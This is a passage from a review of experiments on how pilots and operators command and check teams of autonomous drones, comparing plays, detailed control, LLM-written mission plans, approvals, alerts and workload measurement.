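A pilot who wants to call a play, one of the named team behaviours, needs some way to enter it without letting go of the controls for long. Palmer, Donadio and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing Control Devices for the Supervisory Control of Autonomous Wingmen*, set out a plan to compare three devices in a flight simulator. Sixty participants would fly with autonomous F-16s and call plays with one of the following:

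- a Microsoft Sidewinder, a controller made for computer games
- the stick and throttle of an F-35, which carry switches so that the pilot's hands can stay in place
- a gaming keypad worn on the wrist

The team planned to record brain activity, heartbeat, sweating and eye movements, as well as how much people relied on the drones and how they used each device. These measurements would help to show whether a pilot who calls few plays finds the device awkward or doesn't trust the drones to carry them out.

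With about 20 people per device, the experiment could detect a large difference but might miss a small one. Pilots who have used a fighter's stick and throttle for years already know where the switches are, and would probably do better with them for that reason alone. Testing beginners would compare the devices more fairly but show less about how fighter pilots would manage.

*Autonomous Flight Testbed (AFT)* (Holec, Hockensmith and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulator at the US Air Force Academy that three of the same researchers also worked on. The participant flies an F-35 with three autonomous F-16s. The easier mission has three missile sites to destroy, and the participant may send the F-16s, attack in the F-35 or do both. The harder mission adds two enemy aircraft and a fourth site, which the participant must destroy with the F-35. The participant must also keep the F-35 within limits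 on speed, height and how hard it turns.

Six cadets, none with more than 17 hours of flying experience, tried an early version of the easier mission. Each site had so many possible targets that the cadets became confused and frustrated when selecting one, so the team changed the controls and the instructions. A trial like this helps find faults in a simulator before the real experiment, but it can't show how many drones a fighter pilot could direct.

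### Real pilots and simulated danger

The F-18 aviators were highly realistic participants because they were qualified on the aircraft and already knew the simulator. The nine pilots in the air combat study also had military experience, but they had to learn an unfamiliar cockpit. Their 36 missions also provide less evidence than missions flown by 36 different people would. If two of the nine happened to be unusually good at directing drones, they would noticeably change the averages.

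Simulated danger may also make directing drones look easier than it is. In the air combat study, pilots died in about a quarter of their own encounters with the enemy, a risk few would accept in a real aircraft. People who know they can't be hurt may put less effort into defending themselves and so have more attention for the drones. The F-18 simulators didn't move, so the aviators never had to use the tablet while a hard turn pressed them into their seats. Holec and colleagues say researchers should run more stressful tests before anyone uses autonomous wingmen in combat.

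The software was also more reliable than a pilot could count on in combat. In the F-18 experiment, the tablet always showed a drone in grey once the enemy had shot it down and in green once its picture was ready. A real drone might lose its link and leave the pilot unsure whether it had crashed or was still carrying out its orders. Neither experiment tested what happens when a drone misreads an order or sends a false report. A pilot who had seen that happen would want to check each drone more often, and would have to look away from the fight to do it.

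## Experiments comparing detailed control with higher-level commands

In Andrews's computer model, higher-level orders barely reduced workload, because Andrews assumed the pilot would keep watching the drones. Real people might look away after giving a general order, or spend the time they save on other work. Experimenters can test this by giving people the same job with different kinds of orders.

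### Capturing a flag with plays and waypoints

Some of the first experiments of this kind used RoboFlag, a computer game in which a person directs a team of simulated robots to capture the flag of an opposing team of the same size. *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) reports three experiments with up to eight robots on each side. A simple version of the playbook interface let players send robots to waypoints, call plays, or do both.

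In the first experiment, players couldn't predict whether the opposing team would attack or defend. The playbook interface helped them win more often and more quickly. In the second, players did best when they could mix plays with waypoints, but they rated their workload slightly higher. Plays can therefore improve results without reducing workload, especially if people can still use detailed control.

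The third experiment compared eight versions of the interface. Furukawa, who helped to run the experiment, describes them in *Human Cognitive Simulation for Evaluation of Human-Robot Interface*. They differed in the kind of order a player could give and in which robots could receive it. An order could be a waypoint, a play such as "patrol border", or a "superplay" that set several robots to attack, defend or do a mixture of both. It could go to a single robot, to all of them, or to a group that the player selected. Only one version offered every kind of order for any group.

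Players rated their workload higher with the three versions that had only waypoints than with the four that had only plays or only superplays. This is good evidence that higher-level orders can reduce workload, because the game and the robots were the same throughout. Workload was also higher with eight robots than with four.

Players performed better with the more flexible versions when they had four robots, but not when they had eight. Furukawa suspects that the flexibility created too much work. For each order, a player using the most flexible version had to choose between a waypoint, a play and a superplay, and then select the robots. Players with eight robots may not have had time for so many choices.

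Furukawa tested this explanation with a computer model of the players, which produced high workload for the most flexible version. But the model assumed that people take longer to decide when they have more options, and that they have to step in twice as often with waypoints as with plays, and more often with eight robots than with four. Its results follow largely from these assumptions, so they show that the explanation is possible but not that it is correct. A better test would hide some options from players when they are busy and check whether the advantage returns.

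Flexible control may add less workload in other settings. *sUAS Ground Control Station Capabilities Impact on Fleet Management* reports that people supervising fleets of small drones made more effective decisions with a mix of manual and automated controls, while their workload and response times stayed similar.

### From six actions to two

In 2009, Lisa Fern and Jay Shively compared three ways of attacking a target with drones. With separate tools, the operator had to arm a laser, point it at the target, send the coordinates to an armed drone, switch to that drone, arm its missile and fire. A script combined some of these steps, reducing the six actions to four. With a play, the operator selected "Prosecute Target" and fired. With plays, people responded faster, did better on a second task and rated their workload lower.

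The saving is real, but it comes from pressing fewer buttons. The operator had already decided what to attack, and the steps were always the same. The result is therefore only weak evidence about command by intent, where the software has to work out much more.

A later experiment found no reduction in workload. For *Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control*, Fern, Draper and colleagues (2018) recruited six pairs of young men who played video games for at least ten hours a week but had no military or flying experience. Each pair shared three or five simulated drones. One man watched a building entrance in a city and the other a suburban road. They had to mark civilian vehicles, track military ones and answer chat messages. Their most important job was to attack any military truck on which a gun appeared, after confirming it with a second drone's camera.

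In the manual condition, operators set the drones' routes and pointed each camera by hand. In the second condition, they also had camera aids, one of which linked two cameras to point at the same spot. In the third, they had three plays: watch a point, search a road and prepare an attack.

| Average result | Manual control | Camera aids | Plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed trucks attacked correctly | 56% | 32% | 60% |
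| Time to attack a truck in the city | 65 seconds | 32 seconds | 33 seconds |
| Civilian vehicles marked correctly | 58% | 60% | 66% |
| Chat messages answered | 64% | 54% | 55% |
| Overall score, weighted by importance | 62% | 48% | 66% |

Plays halved the time it took to attack a truck in the city, where tall buildings and other traffic made it hard to find the truck with a second camera. They made no significant difference on the open road. The overall score was not significantly better with plays than with manual control, and people rated their workload near the middle of the NASA-TLX scale in every condition.

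One possible explanation is that people used the time they saved to do more. Fern and colleagues point out that participants marked more civilian vehicles when they had plays, which suggests they had attention to spare. But participants also answered fewer chat messages, which suggests the opposite. Fern and colleagues think the plays and camera aids may have drawn attention from the chat window to the camera pictures. The difference in messages answered was less than one per eight-minute mission, so little can be concluded from it. With only 12 people, the experiment could also have missed a modest change in workload.

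Participants said the camera aids were easy to use and useful for the mission, yet they correctly attacked far fewer of the armed trucks with the aids than without them. Fern and colleagues suggest that participants were still working out when each aid would help. Operators have less to work out with a play called "Prosecute Target", because it is clear from the name when to use it.

Participants scored higher with five drones than with three, and did not rate their workload higher. This differs from the results with the Air Force cadets and the NASA drone pilots, but the job was different too. The number of vehicles to find stayed about the same, so each extra drone added a camera to search with. Each participant also shared the drones with a partner.

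### Describing a rescue mission to a language model

A language model can accept many more orders than a fixed list of plays allows. In *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) used one to plan missions for three simulated drones. One drone mapped obstacles from high up, another searched for survivors with an infrared camera, and the third relayed radio signals.

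The searching drone had to stay above 50 metres until the mapping drone had surveyed the area below it. The relay drone had to stay within 400 metres of the other two and within a kilometre of the base. A mission failed if any drone broke these rules, hit an obstacle or entered a strong-wind zone, which could appear after the first minute.

Ten drone operators took part: three experts, four with intermediate experience and three novices. Each tried four methods in ten randomly generated disaster areas, which makes 400 trials. In the manual method, the operator wrote and debugged a Python program to control the drones. In the other three, a language model wrote the program:

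- The basic version used the language model without extra help.
- The unchecked version gave the model search tactics, the drones' limits and worked examples, and carried out its first plan without asking the operator.
- The full version added a review, in which the operator could approve the plan or say what to change.

| Average result | Manual programming | Basic model | Unchecked plan | Full version |
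|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful missions | 87% | 11% | 62% | 94% |
| Area searched | 94.8% | 71.3% | 92.3% | 96.2% |
| Survivors found | 93.1% | 68.5% | 79.8% | 94.8% |
| Mission time | 1,295 seconds | 393 seconds | 387 seconds | 463 seconds |
| Workload (NASA-TLX, out of 100) | 71.2 | 68.5 | 42.8 | 28.3 |

Compared with manual programming, the full version reduced the average mission time by 64.2%, from about 22 minutes to eight. Workload fell by 42.9 points, or about 60%, though Ji and colleagues report it as a 42.9% reduction.

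These savings are large partly because the manual method required people to write and debug Python code, which probably took up most of the roughly 15 minutes that the unchecked version saved. Ji and colleagues describe the manual method as a traditional command interface, but most drone operators draw routes on a map or choose tasks from a menu, and a fighter pilot would not write code during a mission. Compared with a good map display, the language model might save much less time, or none.

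The success rates of the manual method and the full version are also close. Each method had 100 trials, and a difference of seven or more successes would occur by chance about one time in 11 even if the trials were independent, which they weren't, because each operator did ten trials with each method. Ji and colleagues don't report the order in which people tried the methods, so practice may have improved the results of some methods more than others.

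### How much of the saving comes from planning

Comparing the three language-model versions helps to separate the benefit of handing over the programming from the benefit of good planning. The operator left the programming to software in all three, but with the basic model, workload was only 2.7 points lower than with manual programming, and only 11% of missions succeeded. Adding tactics and examples reduced workload by another 25.7 points and raised the success rate to 62%. Handing over the programming thus saved operators little effort until the software could do it reasonably well. The model, Qwen-14B-Chat, dates from 2023 and was small even then, so its low success rate is a poor guide to how current models would do without added tactics and examples.

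The workload scores partly reflect failure, because NASA-TLX includes ratings of success and frustration. An operator who watches a drone crash because of a bad plan may report a high workload without having done much. That could explain why operators reported a higher workload with the unchecked version than with the full version, even though reviewing a plan is extra work.

A simpler explanation may be that the two figures were swapped. Ji and colleagues write in their discussion that adding the review raised workload from 28.3 to 42.8, but their table and conclusion give the reverse. If the discussion is right, the review added to the operator's work, and the full version reduced workload by 40% compared with manual programming instead of 60%, which would still be a substantial reduction.

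The review seems to have made missions safer. Success rose from 62% to 94%, while average mission time increased by only 76 seconds. Half of the failures in the unchecked version happened when a drone flew into a wind zone that had appeared after the start. In the full version, an operator who received a weather alert could give the software information it lacked, for example by telling it to avoid the north-west, and it would make a new plan. Connecting the weather alerts directly to the planner might have prevented some of the same failures with no work for the operator.

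The disaster areas varied, but the mission was always to map, search and relay. Someone could have written it beforehand as a play, and the operator would then only have had to select the play and mark the area. To measure the benefit of stating a goal in words, researchers would need to vary the mission and have people use the same planning software through either a menu or a language model. The menu might well work better for routine missions, and the language model for missions that aren't on the menu.

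### Faster steering at the same level of command

A better input device can also make people faster, even if they give the same detailed commands. In *Body-Motion Control of a Simulated Aerial Swarm from a First-Person View* (Chen, Giannoli and Floreano, 2026), 14 adults steered a group of 15 simulated drones through a series of gates. Participants wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the view from a drone at the back. They controlled the group's forward and sideways speed, its climb, the direction of the view and the spacing between drones.

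They did this using two sticks and a knob on an ordinary radio transmitter. With the new interface, they leaned to move the group, raised or lowered their hands to change its height, moved their hands apart to spread the drones out and turned their heads to turn the view.

Participants finished the course 19.4% (about 22 seconds) faster with body movements, and 13 of the 14 were faster. This is likely partly because they could change several commands at once. They changed two or more together for 52% of the time they were giving commands, compared with 30% with the transmitter. The body-movement interface also had an advantage because the researchers adjusted it to each person's range of movement and smoothed its signals, but did neither for the transmitter.

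Chen and colleagues found no significant difference in overall workload. The average score was 7.2 points higher with body movements, and all 14 people found these more physically demanding, by 40.7 points on average. If physical demand had an average weight of one sixth in the overall score, this alone would have added about seven points. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think the new interface reduced mental effort. A fighter pilot strapped into a seat also couldn't use most of these movements.

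Each command moved all 15 drones, but participants still had to steer the group through every gate and could not leave it unattended for long.

### When pilots choose the level themselves

In the building-inspection experiment by Xu and colleagues, workload ratings rose with the number of drones. Pilots could leave a drone on autopilot, give it new waypoints or fly it by hand, and they switched between these as they liked, so the ratings don't show how much work each level of command involved.

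The pilots intervened by hand more often with five drones and left more to the autopilot with 15. One pilot took over only when the autopilot couldn't solve a problem, such as when a drone lost satellite navigation and needed to move to a more open space. Another set waypoints for the drones before takeoff, expecting the default routes to cause trouble with 15. Two pilots wanted to put the drones into groups, such as one for each building, which would have let them give commands at a higher level than the system offered.

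Changing levels of control can make a pilot lose track of the mission. An early version of the display automatically turned, zoomed in on and followed any drone the pilot selected. This let pilots take control sooner, but they said it disrupted their awareness of the wider mission. Xu and colleagues replaced it with a gentler zoom that kept more of the surroundings in view. They also limited pilots to flying one drone by hand at a time. The others continued on their own, or held position if they had a serious problem.

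Pilots with larger fleets also understood less about the work's progress. Their average score for knowing how many buildings had finished surfaces fell from 0.85 with five drones to 0.58 with 15. Their score for knowing which buildings had drones working on them rose from 0.65 to 0.80 over the same range, but that question may have become easier. There were only five buildings, so a pilot with 15 drones could often have been right by naming them all.

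### When the goal changes or no play fits

Fern and colleagues tested plays that matched the participants' tasks almost exactly. They warn that a small set of plays is unlikely to suit a mission in which the tasks change often, and that people would then need an easy way to modify the plays.

A simple calculation shows how well a play has to fit. Suppose that it takes *c* seconds to call a play and check what the drones will do, and *m* seconds to give each drone its own order. If the play fits with probability *p*, the pilot spends *c* seconds every time and another *m* seconds whenever it doesn't fit. The average is

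*c* + (1 − *p*) × *m*

A play, a single higher-level command, saves time on average only if the probability that it fits, *p*, is greater than *c*/*m*, where *c* is the time needed to give and check the command and *m* is the time needed to order each drone separately. With four drones and ten seconds for each separate order, *m* is 40 seconds. A play that takes ten seconds saves time if it fits more than a quarter of the time. If the pilot needs another 20 seconds to check the plan, it has to fit more than three quarters of the time. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how slow checking can cancel the benefit of a quick order. The calculation assumes that the pilot notices when a play doesn't fit, and failing to notice could do far more harm than a delay of a few seconds.

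How long a goal remains valid also matters. If stating a goal takes 30 seconds longer than giving the first few separate orders, but then saves ten seconds of work per minute, the goal must remain valid for three minutes before the pilot saves any time overall. A search of a large area could easily last that long. In the air combat simulations that Andrews studied, the whole mission took about nine minutes, and the situation changed every time somebody shot down an aircraft.

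Plays can still be useful when circumstances change. They helped in RoboFlag even though players couldn't predict whether the other side would attack, and players did better still when they could also give waypoints. So pilots will probably need detailed control too, but someone who normally relies on plays may be out of practice with it when one fails.

The experiments that compared detailed control with higher-level commands used three to eight vehicles, and none of the participants had to fly an aircraft at the same time. The RoboFlag players had an opponent but were in no danger, and the rescue drones had no enemy. Plays could be more useful to someone flying a fighter, because a pilot has less time to give separate orders. But a pilot also has less time to check what the drones are doing, so plays could save time while letting more mistakes go unnoticed. To measure both effects, researchers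 would have to put fighter pilots in a cockpit simulator, keep the drones and planning software the same, and change only the kind of order the pilots could give.

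## Experiments with wrong advice, misread orders and repeated approvals

A pilot who gives four drones one order instead of forty waypoints still has to check whether the software interpreted it correctly. The drones will also send requests and advice, for example that a radar is real or that a truck is a target. Several experiments have measured how well people handle such messages, including wrong ones.

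### Wrong advice in an F-16 simulator

*Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) reports an experiment at the training company CAE in which 28 people flew an F-16 simulator and directed four CCAs from a tablet. Half were military pilots averaging about 1,600 flying hours, and the rest had little or no flying experience. Each mission had five suspected air-defence sites, some real and some decoys. The tablet combined the drones' sensor readings into a confidence score for each site, and a score above 80% was a recommendation to attack. Participants could open each drone's readings to check the score. After each decision, a message showed whether they had been right.

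Everyone flew four missions of up to 15 minutes. The scores were right for all five sites in one mission and wrong for all five in another. In the other two, the advice changed after the third site, from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

On a scale from one to five, trust averaged 3.82 in the two missions that began with good advice and 2.37 in the two that began with bad advice. People also followed less of the advice and identified fewer sites correctly in the missions that began with bad advice. Part of the drop in accuracy is automatic, since anyone who follows wrong advice gets the site wrong.

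Scielzo and Lin conclude that early accuracy anchors trust, because trust was not significantly lower when good advice turned bad than when it stayed good. Such persistent trust would be dangerous for a pilot whose drones perform well until the enemy starts jamming them. But average trust over the mission is a poor test of this, because three of the five sites came before the change and the average could stay high even if trust collapsed at the end. The paper's text and table also give different orders for the good and bad advice. In the table, one of the two missions with high trust had only wrong advice, which is hard to believe, so the text is probably correct.

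The experiment reveals little about workload. In two missions, fishing boats turned hostile and participants had to fly around them, but this may not have been demanding enough. Higher workload was associated with worse performance in only one of the four missions.

Advice that is always wrong is also fairly easy to handle, at least for someone who learns the truth after every decision and can start doing the opposite. Advice that is wrong one time in twenty is harder to catch, and a pilot in combat may never find out whether a site was a decoy.

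### Ten targets to approve in fifteen minutes

*Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters* (Hurault, Jarry and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 40 young military aircrew at the French Air and Space Academy. The aircrew wore virtual-reality headsets and flew a simulated fighter low over the ground for 15 minutes. Every 90 seconds, the cockpit displayed a picture with a statement, supposedly from a drone, about where a target was in relation to another object. The aircrew had ten seconds to judge whether the statement was correct.

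After this flight, 18 of them practised 160 such judgements on a desktop computer for about 45 minutes. The other 22 did not practise. Everyone flew again the next day.

| Average result | Trained group, before | Trained group, after | Untrained group, first flight | Untrained group, second flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong judgements | 48% | 25% | 51% | 43% |
| Time per judgement | 7.5 seconds | 6.0 seconds | 7.9 seconds | 7.1 seconds |
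| Workload rating | 14.0 | 12.5 | 14.4 | 13.2 |

Half of the statements were false, so guessing would be wrong about half the time. On the first flight, the aircrew did no better than guessing. Their judgements took up 8% to 9% of the flight and were useless as a check on the drones.

Practice halved the errors, but it didn't reduce workload significantly more than flying the mission again. The workload ratings covered the whole flight, and the judgements took only about a minute of it, so the ratings may have been too coarse to show a difference. Every flight included judgements, so the experiment can't show how much workload approvals add. Hurault and colleagues don't report whether people flew less accurately while answering.

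If each of four drones sent a proposal every 90 seconds, answering them would take about 34% of an untrained pilot's time and about 26% of a trained pilot's. The pilot in the earlier attention budget example had only 40% free for all work with the drones. Proposals might be less frequent in combat, but the decisions would be harder, since a human has to approve any release of live weapons.

A useful drone would also be right far more than half the time, and people who nearly always approve may stop looking closely. *Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen*, from the US defence information centre DSIAC, describes a series of friendly-fire incidents with the Patriot air-defence system. It attributes them to excess trust, which in practice turned a human-in-the-loop system into a fully autonomous weapon.

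### Swarm missions that language models got wrong

A pilot who states a goal in words also has to watch for mistakes in carrying it out. Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues (2026), in *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm*, let language models command ten simulated drones. The model received the mission as text, gave the drones commands such as "take off" or "go to this position", read their reported state and continued until it considered the mission complete. No human intervened along the way. Six models tried four missions ten times each:

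| Successful runs | Cover an area, with a planning tool | Cover an area, without the tool | Form a star | Decide whether to irrigate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.7 | 100% | 70% | 50% | 90% |
| GPT 5.2 | 20% | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 60% | 60% | 20% | 30% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 70% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 8B | low | 0% | 20% | 0% |

The area mission with the tool required every drone to reach its assigned place, land and switch off its motors, while the one without the tool required only a single drone to take off and land inside the area. GPT's 100% is therefore weak evidence that it did better without the tool, as Iannoli and colleagues suggest.

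A common failure was stopping too early. In several runs, GPT sent the drones to the right places but left some of them in the air or with their motors armed. Grok would have scored 100% with the planning tool if landing hadn't counted. The software was supposed to prevent this by reminding the model about drones that were still flying, but the reminders didn't always work.

Drones also collided while forming the star. Iannoli and colleagues had deliberately made this mission difficult by sending drones to distant places in the formation and spacing those places only five metres apart. There were three collisions in GPT's ten runs, two in GLM's and many more in Qwen's.

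In the irrigation mission, the drones had to collect readings from four ground sensors. The model then had to turn on the water if the average humidity was below 57% or the temperature was above 30°C, a rule that one line of ordinary code could have applied correctly every time. GPT and DeepSeek collected all the readings in 90% of their runs but made the right decision in only 40%. GPT tended to irrigate unnecessarily, while DeepSeek tended to leave the water off when irrigation was needed.

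A pilot could see on a map that a drone hadn't landed. The irrigation mistake would be much harder to notice, because all the drones had flown where they should and only someone who looked at the readings would know the decision was wrong.

These models date from 2025, so their success rates are a poor guide to what current ones can do. The three newer models that Sautenkov and colleagues tested completed the planning steps in every mission, but they also had less to do because ordinary software calculated the routes. In six missions, a drone flew over the incident but the image-checking model didn't report it, so the operator received no warning and no picture to review.

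### Explanations also take attention

Designers often propose that drones should explain their actions, so that the human can judge whether they are right. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, tested this with 90-second videos of a display showing four search drones. When a drone changed its behaviour, the display gave the reason, such as "mist detected, flying lower and slower". Each of 78 online volunteers with no drone experience watched one of five videos and rated their workload:

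| What the drones reported | Median workload |
|---|---|
| One event, wrongly (an object mistaken for a person) | 66 |
| One event, correctly (mist) | 72.5 |
| Two events at once, one of them wrongly, with brief explanations | 86 |
| Two events at once, one of them wrongly, with detailed explanations | 84.5 |
| Two events at once, both correctly | 74 |

Workload was lowest in the video where the only report was false, probably because few viewers noticed that it was false. Viewers of that video got only 23% of the details of the situation right, compared with 62.5% when a single drone correctly reported mist. Seven people with drone experience watched all the videos, and five also believed the false report.

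When two reports came at once and both were correct, the median workload score was 74, about the same as for one correct report. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang think this is because viewers of that video didn't have to look back and forth between the map and the drones' cameras to check what had happened. If so, much of the extra workload in the other two videos came from checking. Viewers also checked less thoroughly when there were two reports. More than 80% looked at the camera picture, or wanted to, when there was one report, but only about 20% looked at both pictures when there were two.

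More detailed explanations didn't help. Of the volunteers who saw two events with one false report, 64% understood both drones' actions with brief explanations and 48% with detailed ones. With about 16 people per video, the difference is only two or three people and could easily be chance.

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang also conclude that explanations made people more inclined to believe the drones. Their experiment can't show this, because all five videos had explanations. But Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft describe a similar risk in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*. They write that showing the reasons behind advice can help people decide when to follow it, but can also bias them towards agreeing. They also report that information about the software's confidence did not improve accuracy.

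### Checking every plan or none

Checking every plan brings back much of the work that higher-level orders saved, but a pilot who checks none will miss errors. Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2023) point out that people may deliberately check less advice to keep their workload manageable. Software that keeps changing its plans makes the problem worse because it gives the pilot more to check. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), a review, cites research by Cummings and colleagues in which frequent replanning increased operators' workload.

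As a hypothetical example of the trade-off, suppose four drones together change their plans 60 times an hour, and 5% of the changes, or three an hour, contain a serious error. The pilot takes 20 seconds to check a plan and catches 80% of the errors in the plans checked.

| What the pilot checks | Time spent per hour | Errors missed per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Every change | 20 minutes | 0.6 |
| Half the changes, at random | 10 minutes | 1.8 |
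| The fifth of the changes that software marks as doubtful | 4 minutes | 1.1 |
| Nothing | 0 minutes | 3 |

The figure for doubtful changes assumes that the changes the software marks as doubtful include 80% of the errors. The pilot then misses fewer errors than by checking half the changes at random, and takes less than half the time. If the software's marking were no better than chance, the pilot would miss 2.5 errors an hour.

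Assuming that a busy pilot catches 80% of errors is also optimistic. The French aircrew on their first flight did no better than guessing, which catches half the errors but rejects half the good plans. Spending more time on checks is therefore worthwhile only if the pilot can judge what is on the screen.

How much a pilot checks should also depend on what else the pilot is doing. A commentary in War on the Rocks calls for Air Force guidance on supervising autonomous systems that accounts for how hard a task is for the machine and how much attention the operator can spare.

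### Confirming a plan before it runs

The simplest safeguard is to make the drones wait until the pilot has approved the plan. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments*, tested how much this helps in simulated disasters at a chemical plant. A language model planned the work of drones and ground robots within fixed rules about the order of tasks, and an operator confirmed or corrected its plans when certain events occurred. Without the human check, the score for plan quality fell from 9.8 to 5.9, and the average number of finished tasks fell from 97.6 to 57.4. The check increased the time needed for each plan from 2.5 to 15.2 seconds.

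In a separate test with 18 volunteers, only three of them specialists, the average number of interventions fell from 3.49 with manual planning to 0.79 with the new system. Workload ratings fell too, but it isn't clear by how much, because the paper gives one pair of ratings that differ by about 12% and elsewhere reports a 49% reduction. The system still demanded a lot of attention when the team was large. In an 11-minute simulation with 40 robots, one operator made 140 inputs, or about one every five seconds, which would be far too many for someone flying a fighter.

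People who have time to read a plan may find approval easy. In *Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly* (2025), participants told robots which parts of an electric-car battery to remove, reviewed a list of steps and confirmed it with a single "Go". They rated their workload low, averaging about 15 on NASA-TLX. The process took 198 seconds, compared with roughly 300 for planning by hand. The trial was small and had no comparison interface, and a three-minute process would be slow for air combat.

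A person can approve a plan without seeing what is wrong with it, just as five of the seven people with drone experience believed a person was there when no one was. Ji and colleagues, whose rescue drones also waited for confirmation, therefore go too far when they write that this step completely removes the risk of language-model errors during the mission.

Software can do some of the checking first. *AeroEval* (Astu, Rabha and Simmhan, 2026) describes a system that inspects a drone program written by a language model, flies it in a simulator and sends any faults back for correction, up to three times. If the program still fails, the system refers it to a human. In 50 runs of missions such as surveying an area or tracking a target, the success rate rose from 34% to 88%. Program inspection alone raised it to 44%, and checking the simulated flight alone raised it to 56%. The two checks work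 better together because they catch different mistakes.

This could spare a pilot from looking at many bad plans. But the simulator contains only the obstacles somebody has described to it, so a plan could pass every check and still lead past an unknown missile launcher. A language model also judges most of the simulated flights, and it can make mistakes. Test flights suit a mission that people prepare on the ground better than an order that a pilot gives during a fight.

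### Reporting only the exceptions

The drones could also carry on without approval and alert the pilot only when they need a decision. *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* tested such an alert with people who supervised automated vehicles remotely. The alert appeared ten seconds after a vehicle stopped. The researchers sometimes removed it, and people then stepped in more often, although the researchers had expected them to miss cases that needed them. The researchers think that when the alert was in use, people were reassured that they didn't need to act unless it appeared. If so, an alert can save work even when it isn't showing, as long as people trust it to appear when it should.

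This approach is limited because the software can report only the problems it detects. If a language model misapplies the irrigation rule or an image model misses a fire, the software reports no exception. The pilot therefore has to check some plans that look normal.

Too many alerts can also cause problems. To reduce the work of reviewing pictures, Sautenkov and colleagues suggest showing those most likely to contain an incident first, combining neighbouring pictures into one report, and letting the operator set how certain the software must be before it reports anything. They haven't tested these ideas with people, and requiring more certainty would make the software miss more real incidents.

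Explanations can follow the same principle. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang recommend brief ones when several things happen at once, with more detail when a drone's assessment is uncertain or a mistake could endanger the mission. A display could also give details only when the pilot asks for them, as the CAE tablet did with individual sensor readings. This would suit a pilot who is too busy to read, but the pilot would have to suspect a problem before asking. Neither experiment compared explanations given on request with automatic ones.

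### Cues that direct the pilot's attention

Another kind of aid tracks what the pilot is looking at and gives a cue only if the pilot misses something. Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026), in *Eyes on the Mission*, tested one with 25 students, most of them in military training, who commanded three drones protecting a convoy in a simulation. If an eye tracker showed that the student hadn't looked at an important change, such as the loss of a drone, within three seconds, the display showed a message or a flashing box. Each student did one trial with these cues and one without.

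Students scored higher with the cues overall, but only those who had the cues in their second trial scored higher with them. These students benefited from practice and cues in the same trial, while for the others, practice raised the score in the trial without cues and could have cancelled out the cues' benefit. This pattern would appear if practice and cues helped about equally, so the cues may also help people without practice. The cues did not significantly shorten the time students took to make their first decision after an interruption.

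Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, found that touch cues, alone or combined with visual ones, improved people's awareness of ground and air vehicles without raising workload. But they measured awareness with a questionnaire, so people may have felt better informed without knowing more.

*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, by Kyle Smith of Edwards Air Force Base and Thomas Schnell of the University of Iowa, reports the test closest to conditions in a fighter cockpit. Participants rode through live air combat manoeuvres while simulated autonomous agents appeared to control the aircraft. With a system that helped them divide their attention between the autonomy and their other combat tasks, they did better at those tasks, reported more trust in the autonomy and had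 a lower workload. More trust is an improvement only if the autonomy is reliable, so a good system should sometimes make pilots trust the autonomy less. The participants were monitoring the aircraft they were sitting in and could feel it turn, whereas a pilot with four autonomous wingmen would have to learn almost everything about them from a display.

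## Trained operators supervising dozens of vehicles

Most people in the experiments so far had only just learned the system they were testing. Two studies led by Julie Adams, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, looked at people who already knew their system well and supervised far more vehicles. In one, two commanders sent a swarm of ground robots and small drones through a mock town. In the other, six delivery pilots supervised simulated drones at a training centre. Both studies conclude that one person can supervise dozens of vehicles, and both measure workload the same way.

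### Scoring workload with body-worn sensors

*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes software developed by Adams's group that estimates a person's workload from body signals, on a scale from 0 to 100. A chest strap measures heartbeat, breathing and posture. A microphone records the speed, volume and pitch of the person's speech, and a meter records the noise in the room. For each 30-second stretch of a signal, the software calculates the average, the amount of variation and whether the signal was rising or falling. Neural networks, which are programs that learn patterns from examples, turn these figures into separate scores for thinking, listening, speaking and physical effort. Every five seconds, the software adds these to a score for looking and converts the total to the 0–100 scale.

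The networks learned from workload values produced by IMPRINT, the program Andrews used to model a fighter pilot. Both studies count a score of 60 or more as overload, as IMPRINT does. Underload begins at 25 in the field study and at 20 in the delivery study. An earlier laboratory system that adjusted itself to people's scores improved their performance, so the score contains useful information. But neither study tested whether its participants made more mistakes above 60, so "overload" here means a high score, not a proven loss of performance.

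The delivery pilots wore eye-tracking glasses and armbands that recorded muscle activity. The field commanders wore a virtual-reality headset that left no room for an eye tracker. For their visual workload, Adams and colleagues used a fixed average from an earlier IMPRINT model of someone supervising a single drone. They then calculated

score = 100 × (measured parts + assumed parts) / 70.4

where 70.4 is the highest total in that model. The trouble with a fixed value is that it can't rise when the display gets crowded. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the measured parts come to 25 and the assumed visual part is 10. The score is then 50. If the commander's eyes were much busier than that and the true visual part was 18, the score should have been 61, which counts as overload. One of the two commanders considered vision the largest part of the work, so the field study may well have missed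 some overload. In quiet periods the fixed value would make the score too high.

Stress can also make the score too high because it speeds up the heart and breathing. The software gave one commander very high scores for physical effort while the commander was stressed but hardly moving. The noise meter also kept failing, and the researchers replaced the missing readings with random values based on the good ones.

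### Plays for a swarm in a mock town

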